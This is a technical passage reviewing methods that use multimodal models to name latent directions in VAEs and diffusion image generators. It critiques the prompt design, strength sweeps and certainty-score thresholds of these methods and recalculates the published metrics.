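Zhu and colleagues generate five images per row, each at a different strength $\gamma$. The values run from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 for DDPM, and from 1 to 5 in steps of 1 for Stable Diffusion. Because they are all positive, the row shows changes in only one direction and leaves out the unedited picture, whereas a VAE sweep from −3 to 3 covers both sides of the middle. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ both satisfy its definition, so a direction that makes hair lighter could equally have been one that makes it darker. Adding $\gamma = 0$ and a few negative values would show the multimodal model both ends.

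For DDPM, GPT-4o's published descriptions include a hairstyle that appears lighter, a dog's ears that become more visible, and a church that grows in "complexity and grandeur". The first two are specific enough to check, but the third could describe almost any sequence in which a building gains detail.

Text-to-image models raise a further problem, because the prompt enters the Jacobian and changes the directions. When Park and colleagues computed directions with the prompt "Lion", all the leading ones produced lion-like features. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with the prompt "young appearance", where the explanations of all three leading directions concern youth. These explanations partly repeat the prompt, so they show how the model depicts youth in that picture, but not which attributes would vary without the prompt.

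### Adapters trained on CLIP components

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the pictures a diffusion model generates from a chosen prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and looks for the main ways in which they differ.

First they generate about 5,000 samples from the prompt with different random seeds. At each timestep they estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one by rearranging the formula for the forward process:

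$$\tilde{x}_{0,t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

They pass these estimates through CLIP, a network that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, and compute the principal components of the vectors. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

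A component in CLIP space cannot alter a picture by itself, so the method trains one low-rank adapter for each. An adapter adds a small correction $\Delta W = BA$ to a weight matrix of the generator. At rank one, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so correcting a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix takes 2,560 numbers instead of about 1.6 million. Training minimises

$$1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in the CLIP vector when adapter $i$ is on, and $v_i$ is now the $i$-th principal component. The loss is zero when the adapter moves the picture exactly along its component. Multiplying the correction by a larger or smaller number turns the adapter into a slider, and a series of such settings produces a traversal.

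The procedure finds 64 directions in a version of SDXL that generates images in four steps, taking under two hours on a single A100 graphics card. It does not rely on a U-Net bottleneck and also works on FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer-based generator.

To label the sliders, Gandikota and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet several image pairs for each one and asked it to identify the transformation. Using several pairs guards against naming a detail of one picture, much as using several base codes does for a VAE. They did not measure the accuracy of the labels, and their user studies asked instead whether grids of images were diverse, useful or creative. In an appendix, they say that the labels are "not always accurate" and give an example from the prompt "Scientist". Claude called one slider "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures do not make clear whether the person is a technician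 or a scientist.

The directions also depend on the encoder. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face recognition network, they found finer facial directions. When they removed the encoder and applied the same objective to the generator's output, the sliders mostly controlled colour and shape. The names given to SliderSpace directions therefore describe variations that a particular encoder can distinguish. These directions are also less direct evidence about the generator's internal variables than Jacobian directions are, because each adapter is trained to produce its effect.

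### Names taken from prompts

In *SCALEX*, Zeng and colleagues point out that researchers have to interpret Jacobian directions by hand, which limits how many they can study. They instead give Stable Diffusion a prompt, record the h-space activations as a vector, and use the prompt as the vector's name. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the vector for "a portrait of a woman" gives a direction named by the difference between the two phrases.

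Activations from ordinary denoising are noisy and vary a lot with the timestep, so Zeng and colleagues attach a ready-made adapter that lets the network predict the finished image in one step, and keep the activations from that first prediction. This takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and needs no additional training. In their examples, vectors found this way also work in the model without the adapter.

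They checked the vectors in two ways. In the first, they compared the vector for a neutral prompt about a profession with the vectors for its male and female versions, then generated images from the neutral prompt and had CLIP classify them by gender. CLIP had agreed with hand labels on 96% of 1,800 images. For pilots, the neutral vector was closer to the male version, and only 1.67% of the images showed women. For teachers, the neutral vector was almost equally close to both versions, and 58.33% of the images showed women. The vectors and images match less closely in the middle of the range. The vectors show a slightly stronger male default for doctors than for chefs, but 45% of the doctor images showed women, compared with 11.67% of the chef images.

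In the second check, they added the "woman minus man" vector when generating new images. In the published examples, a king, a farmer and a scientist became women. This comes closer to testing whether the vector's name is accurate, but the evidence is a few selected pictures.

The vector may not change exactly what its prompts describe. Zeng and colleagues note that gendered prompts can bring in other traits, such as age, style or background, and they treat the consistent ones as associations the model has learned. "Woman minus man" could therefore also change the hair or the setting. A multimodal model shown only the images could report such side effects, but *SCALEX* does not include this step.

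The approach is also limited to concepts that appear in the prompts. A large collection of captions widens the range. For example, among vectors from the captions of a 24,700-image food dataset, the items in one cluster had only square plates in common, and another cluster contained rectangular plates. A language model can name such clusters by reading their captions. The method currently needs a U-Net, so it does not apply to transformer-based generators.

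### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature, and researchers hope that it stands for one recognisable thing. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the method to FLUX.1 Schnell, which has 12 billion parameters. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of coefficients $e$ and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

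$$x \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,e + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the features. The naming experiment used a dictionary of 64,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active at any one position in the image.

Most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies in a few dozen directions, and in the first training attempt more than 99% of the features never became active. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component had equal variance reduced that share to below 30%.

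Gemini 2.0 Flash names each feature. It receives the images that activate the feature most strongly, with the active regions painted blue, and writes a shared explanation. It then classifies single images by whether they fit that explanation. By this measure, the sparse autoencoder features were generally easier to interpret than the network's individual neurons. Shabalin and colleagues caution that the pipeline may favour simple properties such as colour, and leave that question open.

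This naming involves no perturbation. The explanation describes when a feature is active, and the test checks the same thing. To explore whether a feature also causes the content it is named for to appear, Shabalin and colleagues added the feature's vector to the activations in part of the image. The effect often matched the images that had activated the feature. But a feature for anime style changed the output for the prompt "A cartoon" and had no effect for "A person". Subtracting a feature removed only small details.

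An explanation can therefore describe accurately when a feature is active even if increasing that feature has no effect. The perturbation procedure would reveal such cases if a multimodal model described the steered images and someone compared those descriptions with the first explanation.

### Choosing the strength

A VAE's Gaussian prior supplies a natural range for a sweep. Diffusion directions have no equivalent, and the right strength depends on the model and the timestep. Park and colleagues used these values of $\gamma$ for a single editing step:

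| Generator | Timestep of the edit | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models without text prompts | $T$ (pure noise) | 0.5 |
| | $0.8T$ | 1 |
| | $0.6T$ | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | $0.7T$ | 1 |
| | $0.6T$ | 2 |

Without prompts, the strength rises eightfold between $T$ and $0.6T$. The DDPM range in *LatentExplainer* ends at 0.5, the table's value for $T$, but the paper lists its strengths without a timestep, so it is hard to tell whether they are comparable to those in the table. The size of the shift also depends on the length of the direction vector and the number of editing steps, so the length of the actual shift, $\|\tilde{z}-z\|$, as a fraction of $\|z\|$ would be more informative than the strength.

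If the strength is too low, the images look alike and the multimodal model may answer "No clear explanation" even for a direction that works. One check is to measure the difference between the pictures generated at $\gamma = 0$ and at the largest $\gamma$. If the difference is tiny, the sweep is too short to support any conclusion. The two runs must share all their random numbers. Park and colleagues add fresh noise over the last fifth of the process in models without prompts, and with different seeds that noise alone would make the pictures differ.

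Too strong an edit damages the picture or turns it into a different one. Even a small shift can be too large, because the length of high-dimensional random noise varies very little. A random noise image with 196,608 values has an average length of about 443, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 50 raises the length to 446, about four standard deviations above the average, even though the shift is only 11% as long as the original noise. The network then receives an input unlike the noise it was trained on. Rescaling the shifted noise to its original length removes this particular problem for edits at $T$.

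Damage of this kind can produce a fluent but useless description, such as "the image becomes more textured". A good control is to shift the same noisy image by the same length along a random vector and send the resulting row of images to the multimodal model too. If the two descriptions agree, the direction's name probably refers to the damage.

Park and colleagues found that some directions in Stable Diffusion cause abrupt changes. A row of five images may then contain two pictures of one animal and three of another, which a multimodal model could easily describe as a gradual transformation. Measuring the difference between neighbouring images, in pixels or in CLIP space, would reveal the jump. The researcher can then generate more images around it or stop the sweep before it.

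### Directions that hold for one image or one timestep

A VAE has the same latent variables for every image, but a Jacobian direction in a diffusion model is specific to the image and timestep used to compute it. The first direction for one face may therefore have a different effect from the first direction for another. This is a serious obstacle to naming the directions, because a name should describe the generator as a whole.

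To measure how fast the directions diverge, Park and colleagues took pairs from 15 samples and computed the angles between the subspaces of h-space spanned by each sample's leading directions. The subspaces were most similar at $T$ and became less similar as denoising went on. They also tried transferring a direction from one image to another by projecting its counterpart $u_i$ in h-space onto the second image's leading directions and mapping the result back to the noisy image. The transferred direction made the same kind of change in both images at $T$, but the results were unsatisfactory at $0.6T$.

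Edits at $T$ change coarse attributes such as age and species, while edits at $0.6T$ change finer ones such as nose colour and facial expression. The directions that control fine detail are therefore the hardest to give a name that holds across the whole generator. Naming is harder still in Stable Diffusion, because its directions at $T$ tend to cause drastic, unexpected changes except in landscapes.

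To check whether a name holds across images, a researcher can transfer the direction to perhaps ten others, generate a row from each, and have the multimodal model describe every row separately. The number of rows with the same change shows how widely the name applies. Using the first direction of each new image would not test this, since those may be ten different directions. For a text-to-image model, the ten images should come from several unrelated prompts, because the anime feature in FLUX, for example, would look universal if the sample contained only cartoons.

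The adapters in *SliderSpace* should do better here because their training covers many seeds and all timesteps, although they still start from one prompt. Gandikota and colleagues show selected examples of sliders for "person" that also work on "police", "athlete" and even "dog", but they don't report a success rate.

The leading directions stay fairly similar across timesteps in models trained on CelebA-HQ faces, but not in models trained on ImageNet, a much more varied collection. Each direction should therefore be applied at two or three timesteps, with the strength adjusted so that the pictures change by a similar amount, and the descriptions compared. If they differ, the direction's name should include the timestep, as in "at $0.6T$, the smile widens".

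Methods that intervene at several steps need the same care. Gandikota and colleagues found that a slider active throughout generation changes the picture's structure, while one that skips the first step edits more precisely. Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps in their examples, because steering all seven left visible artefacts. In both cases the name should come from images made with the schedule that later users will apply.

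## Telling the multimodal model what the generator assumes

In *LatentExplainer*, Zhu and colleagues show the multimodal model rows of images and ask, "What is the pattern of change?" Before the question, they add a sentence or two stating the generator's inductive bias, and they generate extra rows of images to match. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, removing these sentences lowered the scores most. The sentences are based on formulas about the latent variables, but they follow the formulas less closely than they seem to.

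### Three assumptions

The framework covers three types of inductive bias. In the formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two different values.

Disentanglement bias means that the latent variables are independent:

$$p(z_i \mid z_{i'}=\alpha) = p(z_i \mid z_{i'}=\beta), \quad i \neq i'$$

According to Zhu and colleagues, DDPM and β-TCVAE (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*) are biased toward independent latent variables, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't change the distribution of another. To convey this bias to the multimodal model, the researcher shows it two rows of images. The first row is an ordinary traversal of $z_i$. For the second, the researcher shifts another latent variable and then traverses $z_i$ again. The prompt is "These two rows of images show the same pattern of change despite other variations."

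Combination bias means that the latent variables form groups. The equation above holds between variables from different groups and fails within a group:

$$p(z_i \mid z_{i'}=\alpha) \neq p(z_i \mid z_{i'}=\beta), \quad z_i, z_{i'} \in G$$

The example is the conditional subspace VAE (CSVAE), from *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* by Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018). The researcher traverses a latent variable three times, first as usual, then after shifting a variable from another group, and then after shifting one from the same group. According to the prompt, the first two rows share a pattern, while the pattern in the last two "should change given other variations". If there are only three rows, the ordinary traversal belongs in the middle because both comparisons use it.

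Conditional bias ties a group of latent variables $G_k$ to a known property $p_k$, such as age:

$$p(z_i \mid p_k=\alpha) \neq p(z_i \mid p_k=\beta), \quad z_i \in G_k$$

The two sides are equal for variables outside the group. Zhu and colleagues use CSVAE again here, as well as Stable Diffusion. This prompt refers to a single row and names the property. According to the prompt, the row will change as the property varies if the pattern of change is associated with the property's group, and "will remain constant" for a variable outside the group. The second claim is misleading if taken literally, because such a variable may still change the background or the lighting.

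### From formula to sentence

A lookup table connects the symbols to words:

| Symbol | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|
| $p(z_i \mid \cdot)$ | pattern of change |
| $p(z_i \mid z_{i'})$ with $i \neq i'$ | other variations |
| $p_k$ | property of interest |
| $G$ | a group |
| $\in$ and $\notin$ | associated with, not associated with |
| $=$ and $\neq$ | same, change |

The formula $p(z_i \mid z_j=a) = p(z_i \mid z_j=b)$ translates to "same pattern of change despite other variations". The distribution of $z_i$ becomes "pattern of change", the two values of $z_j$ become "other variations", and the equals sign becomes "same". The table has no entry for "despite" or for the rows of images, so the translation also relies on a sentence template.

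For a new formula, a language model writes the prompt. The program first extracts the formula's symbols. The language model then gives each symbol a meaning, using a few worked examples and any information the user supplies, such as "$p_k$ is age", and combines the formula and the meanings into a prompt. In one published example, the language model turns the formula $p(z_1 \mid z_3=\alpha) = p(z_1 \mid z_3=\beta)$ into a prompt in which the first variable's effect stays the same "regardless of variations in the third latent variable".

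These generated prompts need proofreading. The one for combination bias wrongly describes the first latent variable itself as something that "remains the same" when the second varies. The first variable changes along every row, and only its effect is supposed to stay the same. The phrase "third latent variable" is also useless to a multimodal model that receives unlabeled pictures.

A language model also acts as a coding agent. It works out how the formula should alter the perturbation code, for example which variable to shift before the second traversal, then tests and refines the code. Mistakes are easy to overlook because a row made by shifting the wrong variable looks just as convincing. Printing the latent codes would reveal these mistakes, since only the explained variable should change within a row and only the shifted variable should differ between corresponding images in two rows.

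### An example with 3DShapes

Suppose a β-TCVAE with six latent variables has learned 3DShapes, and $z_3$ needs a name. The base code is

$$z = (0.4,\; -1.1,\; z_3,\; 0.2,\; -0.8,\; 0.9)$$

In row 1, $z_3$ takes the values −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, and the images show a blue cylinder growing. Row 2 repeats the sweep with $z_5$ changed from −0.8 to 1.2, and the images show a red cylinder growing.

With row 1 alone, "a blue cylinder grows" and "the object grows" are equally good descriptions. Row 2 rules out the first. Since only $z_3$ varies within a row, it must cause any change from left to right. The colour differs between the rows but stays constant within each, so it depends on $z_5$. The object grows in both rows, so growth is the best candidate for the name of $z_3$.

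This pair of rows tests only whether the effect of $z_3$ survives a change in $z_5$. The formula covers all five other variables, and testing them one at a time takes five extra rows. Shifting all five at once takes fewer rows, but if the rows then disagree, it's unclear which variable is responsible.

The instruction to look for a shared change seems to help. In Zhu and colleagues' DDPM examples, GPT-4o received two rows with and without this instruction. Without it, GPT-4o tended to answer "no clear explanation" or give a description that fitted only one row.

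### Independence does not make the rows match

The formula gives the probability that values of the latent variables occur together, while the prompt describes how the pictures change when one value changes. That change depends on the decoder, which is not in the formula.

Any VAE with a standard Gaussian prior satisfies the disentanglement formula, even before training. Rotating the latent space doesn't change this, since $Rz$ has covariance $RIR^\top = I$ for any rotation $R$.

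Four simple generators show how the prompt can fail to match the formula. Each draws a shape whose size and horizontal position depend on two latent variables.

| Generator | Formula holds | Rows show the same change | Each variable controls one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size $= z_1$, position $= z_2$, independent variables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size $= (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, position $= (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, independent variables | Yes | Yes | No |
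| Size $= z_1$, position $= z_1 z_2$, independent variables | Yes | No | No |
| Size $= z_1$, position $= z_2$, correlated variables | No | Yes | Yes |

In the rotated generator, raising $z_1$ makes the shape grow and move right, whatever the value of $z_2$. Both rows therefore show the same two changes. The formula and the prompt are both true, but $z_1$ is entangled.

When position equals $z_1 z_2$, as in an earlier example, the sign of $z_2$ determines which way the shape moves as $z_1$ increases. The prompt is then false, and a multimodal model that relies on it might answer "the shape grows" and leave out the movement.

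Variables can be correlated even if each one changes only one thing. For example, large shapes might mostly appear on the right. The prompt is still accurate in that case, although the formula wrongly treats the variables as independent.

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues about entangled counterparts extends beyond rotations and also covers priors that a rotation would alter, such as a uniform distribution over a square. If the function that mixes the variables is nonlinear, the effect of one new variable may depend on the others. A second row could then reveal the mixing, although it would not for the rotated generator above.

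### What the β-TCVAE penalty adds

β-TCVAE goes further than the formula requires. Chen and colleagues consider the aggregate posterior, which is the encoder's distribution averaged over all $N$ training images:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z \mid x_n)$$

This is how the latent variables are distributed for real data. They can depend on each other here even if they are independent under the prior. Chen and colleagues show that the average KL penalty splits into three parts:

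$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x_n)\,\|\,p(z)\right) = I_q(z;n) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right)$$

The mutual information $I_q(z;n)$ measures how much information a latent code contains about which image it came from. The middle term, called total correlation, is zero only when the latent variables are independent across the data. The final sum measures how far each variable's own distribution is from the prior. β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β, whereas β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation. β-TCVAE can therefore penalise dependence heavily without pushing the model harder to discard information about the image.

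Zero total correlation is also stricter than the formula, which compares only two variables at a time. Suppose $z_3$ is positive whenever $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign, and negative otherwise. With symmetric distributions, any two of the variables can be independent, so the formula would miss that two of them together determine the sign of the third.

The total correlation penalty still can't distinguish between rotations if the aggregate posterior is a standard Gaussian, because every rotation of it also has zero total correlation. Independent variables that are not Gaussian usually become dependent when rotated, which increases the penalty, but the last part of the KL penalty pushes each variable towards a Gaussian.

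There is some evidence that the penalty helps in practice. Chen and colleagues measure disentanglement with the mutual information gap. For each true factor, they find the latent variable that carries the most information about it, subtract the runner-up's information, and divide by the factor's entropy, then average the results over all factors. On average over 40 random initialisations for each β, β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation scored higher on dSprites and on synthetic faces. The better half of individual runs scored fairly high, but the rest could still do poorly.

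Locatello and colleagues also find large differences between runs. In their experiments, the choice of training objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The trend in Chen and colleagues' averages can still hold, but someone naming latent variables usually has just one trained network, which may not follow that trend.

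Tuning settings on a labelled dataset helps only a little on a different dataset. When Locatello and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on one dataset, a new run with those settings was at least as good as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset, but only 59.3% of the time on a different one. Settings tuned on 3DShapes are therefore a weak guide for CelebA-HQ, where the true factors are unknown. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled, so the choice of metric matters too.

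Anyone checking independence directly must also choose between codes sampled from the encoder and the encoder's means. Locatello and colleagues found that, as regularisation increased, total correlation fell for the sampled codes but generally rose for the means. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) also concludes that the means can stay entangled when the aggregate posterior factorises.

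The means of two latent variables can be strongly correlated even when their sampled codes are not. Suppose the means each have variance 0.04 across the data and covariance 0.03, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.96 to each. The correlation of the means is $0.03/0.04 = 0.75$. Sampling raises each variance to 1 but leaves the covariance unchanged, so the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.03. These variables are nearly inactive, so the high correlation between their means is no reason to expect entangled traversals.

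Low total correlation also doesn't guarantee one attribute per variable. Chen and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE on celebrity faces and labelled one traversal "Mustache (shared with Glasses)" and another "Glasses (shared with Mustache)". They explain that some attributes appear in only one direction of a latent variable, so these labels apparently describe two halves of the same variable. A full sweep from −3 to 3 might show glasses disappearing and then a moustache growing, and a good description would have to mention both.

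### Does independent noise disentangle DDPM?

Zhu and colleagues justify the disentanglement prompt for DDPM by noting that the forward process adds independent Gaussian noise and ends in noise with a diagonal covariance matrix. They take this to mean that the latent factors are independent.

The noise values are independent at the final step $T$, but each latent direction we need to name combines all of them. For standard Gaussian noise, the amounts along any two perpendicular directions are independent, so the formula holds for random directions as well as carefully chosen ones. We have already seen that random directions distort the picture without producing a change that can be named.

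Before step $T$, even the pixel values are dependent, because part of the original image remains. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.9 in clean images. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, half of each noisy pixel's variance comes from the image and half from the noise, so the correlation is still 0.45.

The denoising network can turn independent noise into linked visual features. Park and colleagues' method produces perpendicular directions, yet one that added a beard also turned a woman into a man. The independence of DDPM's noise is therefore no reason to expect disentangled directions.

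The second row of images is still worth generating, whatever the generator, because it shows whether a direction has the same effect after a shift along another direction. However, Jacobian directions are specific to the image used to compute them, and a large enough shift produces a different image. If the direction's effect differs between the rows, the shift may have been too large for the direction to keep its meaning.

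### The groups in CSVAE

CSVAE's assumptions are better justified because they are part of its design. Klys and colleagues split the latent variables into $z$ and $w$. Each binary label, such as "wears glasses", gets its own two-dimensional block of $w$, and $z$ holds everything else. A separate network learns to predict the labels from $z$, while the encoder learns to make this prediction fail. This pushes information about the labels out of $z$ and into $w$.

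The prior for each block depends on its label. Both coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 for one label value, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for the other. The distribution of $w$ therefore depends strongly on the property, as the conditional formula requires.

Zhu and colleagues also describe the variables within each group as correlated. For a block of $w$, this is true when both label values are mixed together. If the two values are equally common, the covariance between the coordinates is $0.25 \times 3 \times 3 = 2.25$ and each coordinate's variance is $2.25 + (0.01+1)/2 = 2.755$, so their correlation is about 0.82. But all of this correlation comes from the label, because the prior makes the two coordinates independent once the label is known.

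The assumption doesn't seem to hold within $z$. *DISSECT* (2021), which uses CSVAE as a baseline for explaining classifiers, gives $z$ a Gaussian prior with equal variances and no correlations. Under that prior, the variables in $z$ are independent of each other and of $w$.

Correlation within a block also doesn't imply that the rows should differ. If one coordinate controls the thickness of the glasses' rims and the other controls the tint of the lenses, the two could be highly correlated and still have separate effects on the image. In the CSVAE example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o describes three variables as the ground colour, the background colour and the object's shape. These names are plausible, but they don't suggest that the effect of one variable depends on another.

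The sweep range should also suit the prior. Zhu and colleagues use −3 to 3 for all their VAEs, based on the standard Gaussian. If they kept the original CSVAE prior, this range fits $w$ badly. Two of the five images would show $w$ at −3 and −1.5, where almost no codes lie, and about half the codes in the cluster around 3 would lie beyond the end of the sweep. A range of roughly 0 to 5 would fit better.

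How well $w$ controls a label also varies. Klys and colleagues changed the expressions of faces by moving $w$, and a classifier recognised the intended expression 98.7% of the time for happiness but only 47.1% for sadness. It is therefore worth checking that a group is associated with a property in the generator being explained before telling a multimodal model that it is.

For Stable Diffusion, the conditional formula is false at the start of generation, because the initial noise has the same distribution for every text prompt. The text affects what the network does with that noise, and therefore changes the distribution of the noisy images at later steps. The prompt's influence on the picture doesn't mean that a given latent direction controls a property named in the prompt.

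### When the question contains the answer

Another concern is that the multimodal model could just repeat the property named in the conditional prompt. In the earlier "young appearance" example, where all three descriptions concerned youth, Stable Diffusion uses that phrase to generate the images, and GPT-4o also receives it as the property of interest. Without the inductive bias prompt, GPT-4o finds no clear explanation or only lists features of the images.

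Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the prompt helps GPT-4o recognise the underlying concept. But GPT-4o could instead have copied the concept from the question, and the comparison can't show which happened. Even if all three descriptions are true, a user can't learn from them how the directions differ.

The original wording is conditional ("If the pattern of change is associated…"), which leaves some room for disagreement. The automatically generated version is more leading. When the user specifies age as the property, it states that the pattern of change "is associated with age". Human annotators saw the same prompts as the multimodal models, so their reference descriptions may reflect the same suggestion.

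Naming a false property in the prompt would directly test whether the named property influences the multimodal model's descriptions. The prompt could name object size as the property of interest for 3DShapes traversals in which only the wall colour changes. The test would count how often the model describes a change in size, then repeat the count with the correct property and with no property, keeping the images and the rest of the prompt the same. For faces, human annotators would first have to confirm that the false property stays constant.

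The results would show how much an answer is worth. Suppose the prompt names age, and the model reports an age change in 90% of traversals where age changes but also in 70% of those where it doesn't. If half of all traversals involve age, the probability that such a report is correct is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.7} \approx 56\%$$

This probability is barely higher than the 50% we started with. If the rate of false reports fell to 5%, it would be about 95%. A control like this could show that a leading prompt is harmless with one multimodal model but useless with another.

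The disentanglement prompt needs a similar control, even though it names no property. We can show the multimodal model an object growing in one row and a wall changing colour in the row below, and tell it that both rows show the same pattern. The right answer is "No clear explanation". A model that reports a common pattern here might also report a nonexistent one for a real latent variable.

The best argument for inductive bias prompts is that they explain the experiment to the multimodal model. A person shown two rows of pictures without context might not know whether to describe both rows, compare them or look for a common change, so it is fair to tell them what to compare. The model can also reject the suggestion by choosing to give no explanation. When a property's influence has been confirmed, naming it can help the model summarise smoother skin and a rounder face as "younger".

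This argument works best for statements that are true by construction. The researcher knows which variable moved and what stayed fixed, but not whether the resulting changes match. A safer prompt for the two-row case would be:

> Both rows vary the same latent variable from different starting points. List every change that appears in both rows, then any change that appears in only one.

For the generator whose position equals $z_1 z_2$, this would let the multimodal model report that the shape grows in both rows but moves in opposite directions. For the rotated generator, it could report growth and movement together. A follow-up question can ask about any property of interest after the model has described the images without being told about it.

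## Sampling several descriptions and deciding when to give none

A multimodal model can answer the same question about the same images differently each time because it samples its words from a probability distribution. In both papers, Zhu and colleagues use this variation to decide whether to give a description.

### The certainty score

The researcher sends the same images and prompt $n$ times and collects the answers $r_1,\dots,r_n$. A text-embedding network turns each answer into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The certainty score is the average over all pairs:

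$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

If $S$ is at least as large as a threshold $\varepsilon$, the method returns the answer with the highest mean similarity to the others. Otherwise it returns "No clear explanation".

Suppose we sample three descriptions of a traversal. The first and second have a similarity of 0.8, the first and third 0.6, and the second and third 0.5.

| Answer | Similarity to the other two | Mean |
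|---|---|---|
| "The object grows from left to right" | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.70 |
| "The object gets larger" | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.65 |
| "The object gets larger and brighter" | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.55 |

The certainty score is $(0.8+0.6+0.5)/3 \approx 0.633$, so the method returns the first answer if the threshold is 0.6 and no answer if it is 0.7.

The method picks one answer instead of combining them all. If the object really does get brighter, the method rejects the only complete answer because the other two leave out the brightness.

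If the multimodal model answers "No clear explanation", the formula treats this refusal like any other answer, so five identical refusals get the highest possible certainty score, 1. The final output is still correct, since the most central answer is a refusal, but the score means the opposite of what it should. Mixed answers are worse. Suppose two of five answers are refusals, the other three are descriptions with similarities of 0.8 to each other, and each refusal has a similarity of 0.1 to each description. The score is $(1 + 3\times 0.8 + 6\times 0.1)/10 = 0.40$, so the method returns a description if the threshold is below 0.40. It would be better to count the refusals first and compute the score only from the remaining answers.

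Stock phrases can also inflate the score. Many of GPT-4o's published answers begin with "The pattern of change", which makes descriptions of different changes look more alike. This is easy to fix by removing such openings before computing the similarities.

### Two thresholds on different scales

To set a threshold, people first label each traversal as interpretable or not. The 2024 workshop study counts a traversal as interpretable if a human can see a clear pattern in the images, while *LatentExplainer* requires at least two of three annotators to see one. The researchers then choose the threshold whose accept-or-reject decisions best match the labels. The workshop study measured the match by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and chose a threshold of 0.7434. *LatentExplainer* used the Jaccard index and chose 0.2617, although another version of the paper describes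 using AUC.

It may look as if the second paper accepts much weaker agreement, but the two numbers can't be compared. The 2024 formula, as printed, is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1,\,j\neq i}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j), \qquad C = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The double sum includes each pair twice, once as $(r_1,r_2)$ and once as $(r_2,r_1)$, but $C$ counts it only once, so the result is twice the average. For the three answers above, the sum is 3.8 and $C$ is 3, so the formula gives 1.267, but an average of cosine similarities cannot exceed 1. *LatentExplainer* divides by $n(n-1)$ and would give the correct 0.633.

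If the 2024 code followed the printed formula, the threshold of 0.7434 corresponds to an average similarity of only 0.3717, but if the mistake is only in the text, 0.7434 is the average similarity itself. The published scores fit both cases. In the workshop study's example of a VAE trained on 3DShapes, the six latent variables score from 0.7257 to 0.8178, and both these values and their halves are plausible averages.

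*LatentExplainer* reports certainty scores for fifteen example descriptions, from 0.3915 for a rotating shape to 0.7532 for a ball that changes colour. A threshold of 0.7434 would reject fourteen of them, while one half as high, 0.3717, would accept them all. The papers also used different multimodal models and prompts, which alone is reason not to apply either threshold to the other experiment.

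### What the 2024 scores say about the filter

In the workshop study, Zhu and colleagues tested cosine similarity and ROUGE-L, a lexical similarity score based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order. They report an AUC of 0.9694 for cosine similarity and 0.6898 for ROUGE-L, and describe the overall performance as excellent.

The paper doesn't report the counts behind these scores, but they can be calculated. Precision is the share of accepted traversals that are interpretable, and recall is the share of interpretable traversals that the filter accepts. The recalls of 0.9388 and 0.9796 equal 46/49 and 48/49. The experiment had 54 traversals, so 49 were interpretable and five were not. The lexical filter's precision of 0.9412 equals 48/51, so it also accepted three of the five uninterpretable traversals. The cosine filter had a precision of 1, so it accepted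 none of them.

The AUCs fit these counts as well, but in an unexpected way. AUC normally measures how well a score ranks interpretable traversals above uninterpretable ones across all thresholds, so it can't be used to choose between thresholds. The reported values instead match the average of two rates at a single threshold, recall and the share of uninterpretable traversals rejected:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{46}{49}+\tfrac{5}{5}\right)=0.9694, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{48}{49}+\tfrac{2}{5}\right)=0.6898$$

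This is the AUC from treating the accept-or-reject decisions themselves as scores. The table compares the two filters with a rule that accepts everything. All the counts, the last two rows and the last column were calculated for this report and do not appear in the workshop study.

| | Cosine | Lexical | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable traversals accepted, of 49 | 46 | 48 | 49 |
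| Uninterpretable traversals rejected, of 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.907 |
| Recall | 0.939 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.968 | 0.960 | 0.951 |
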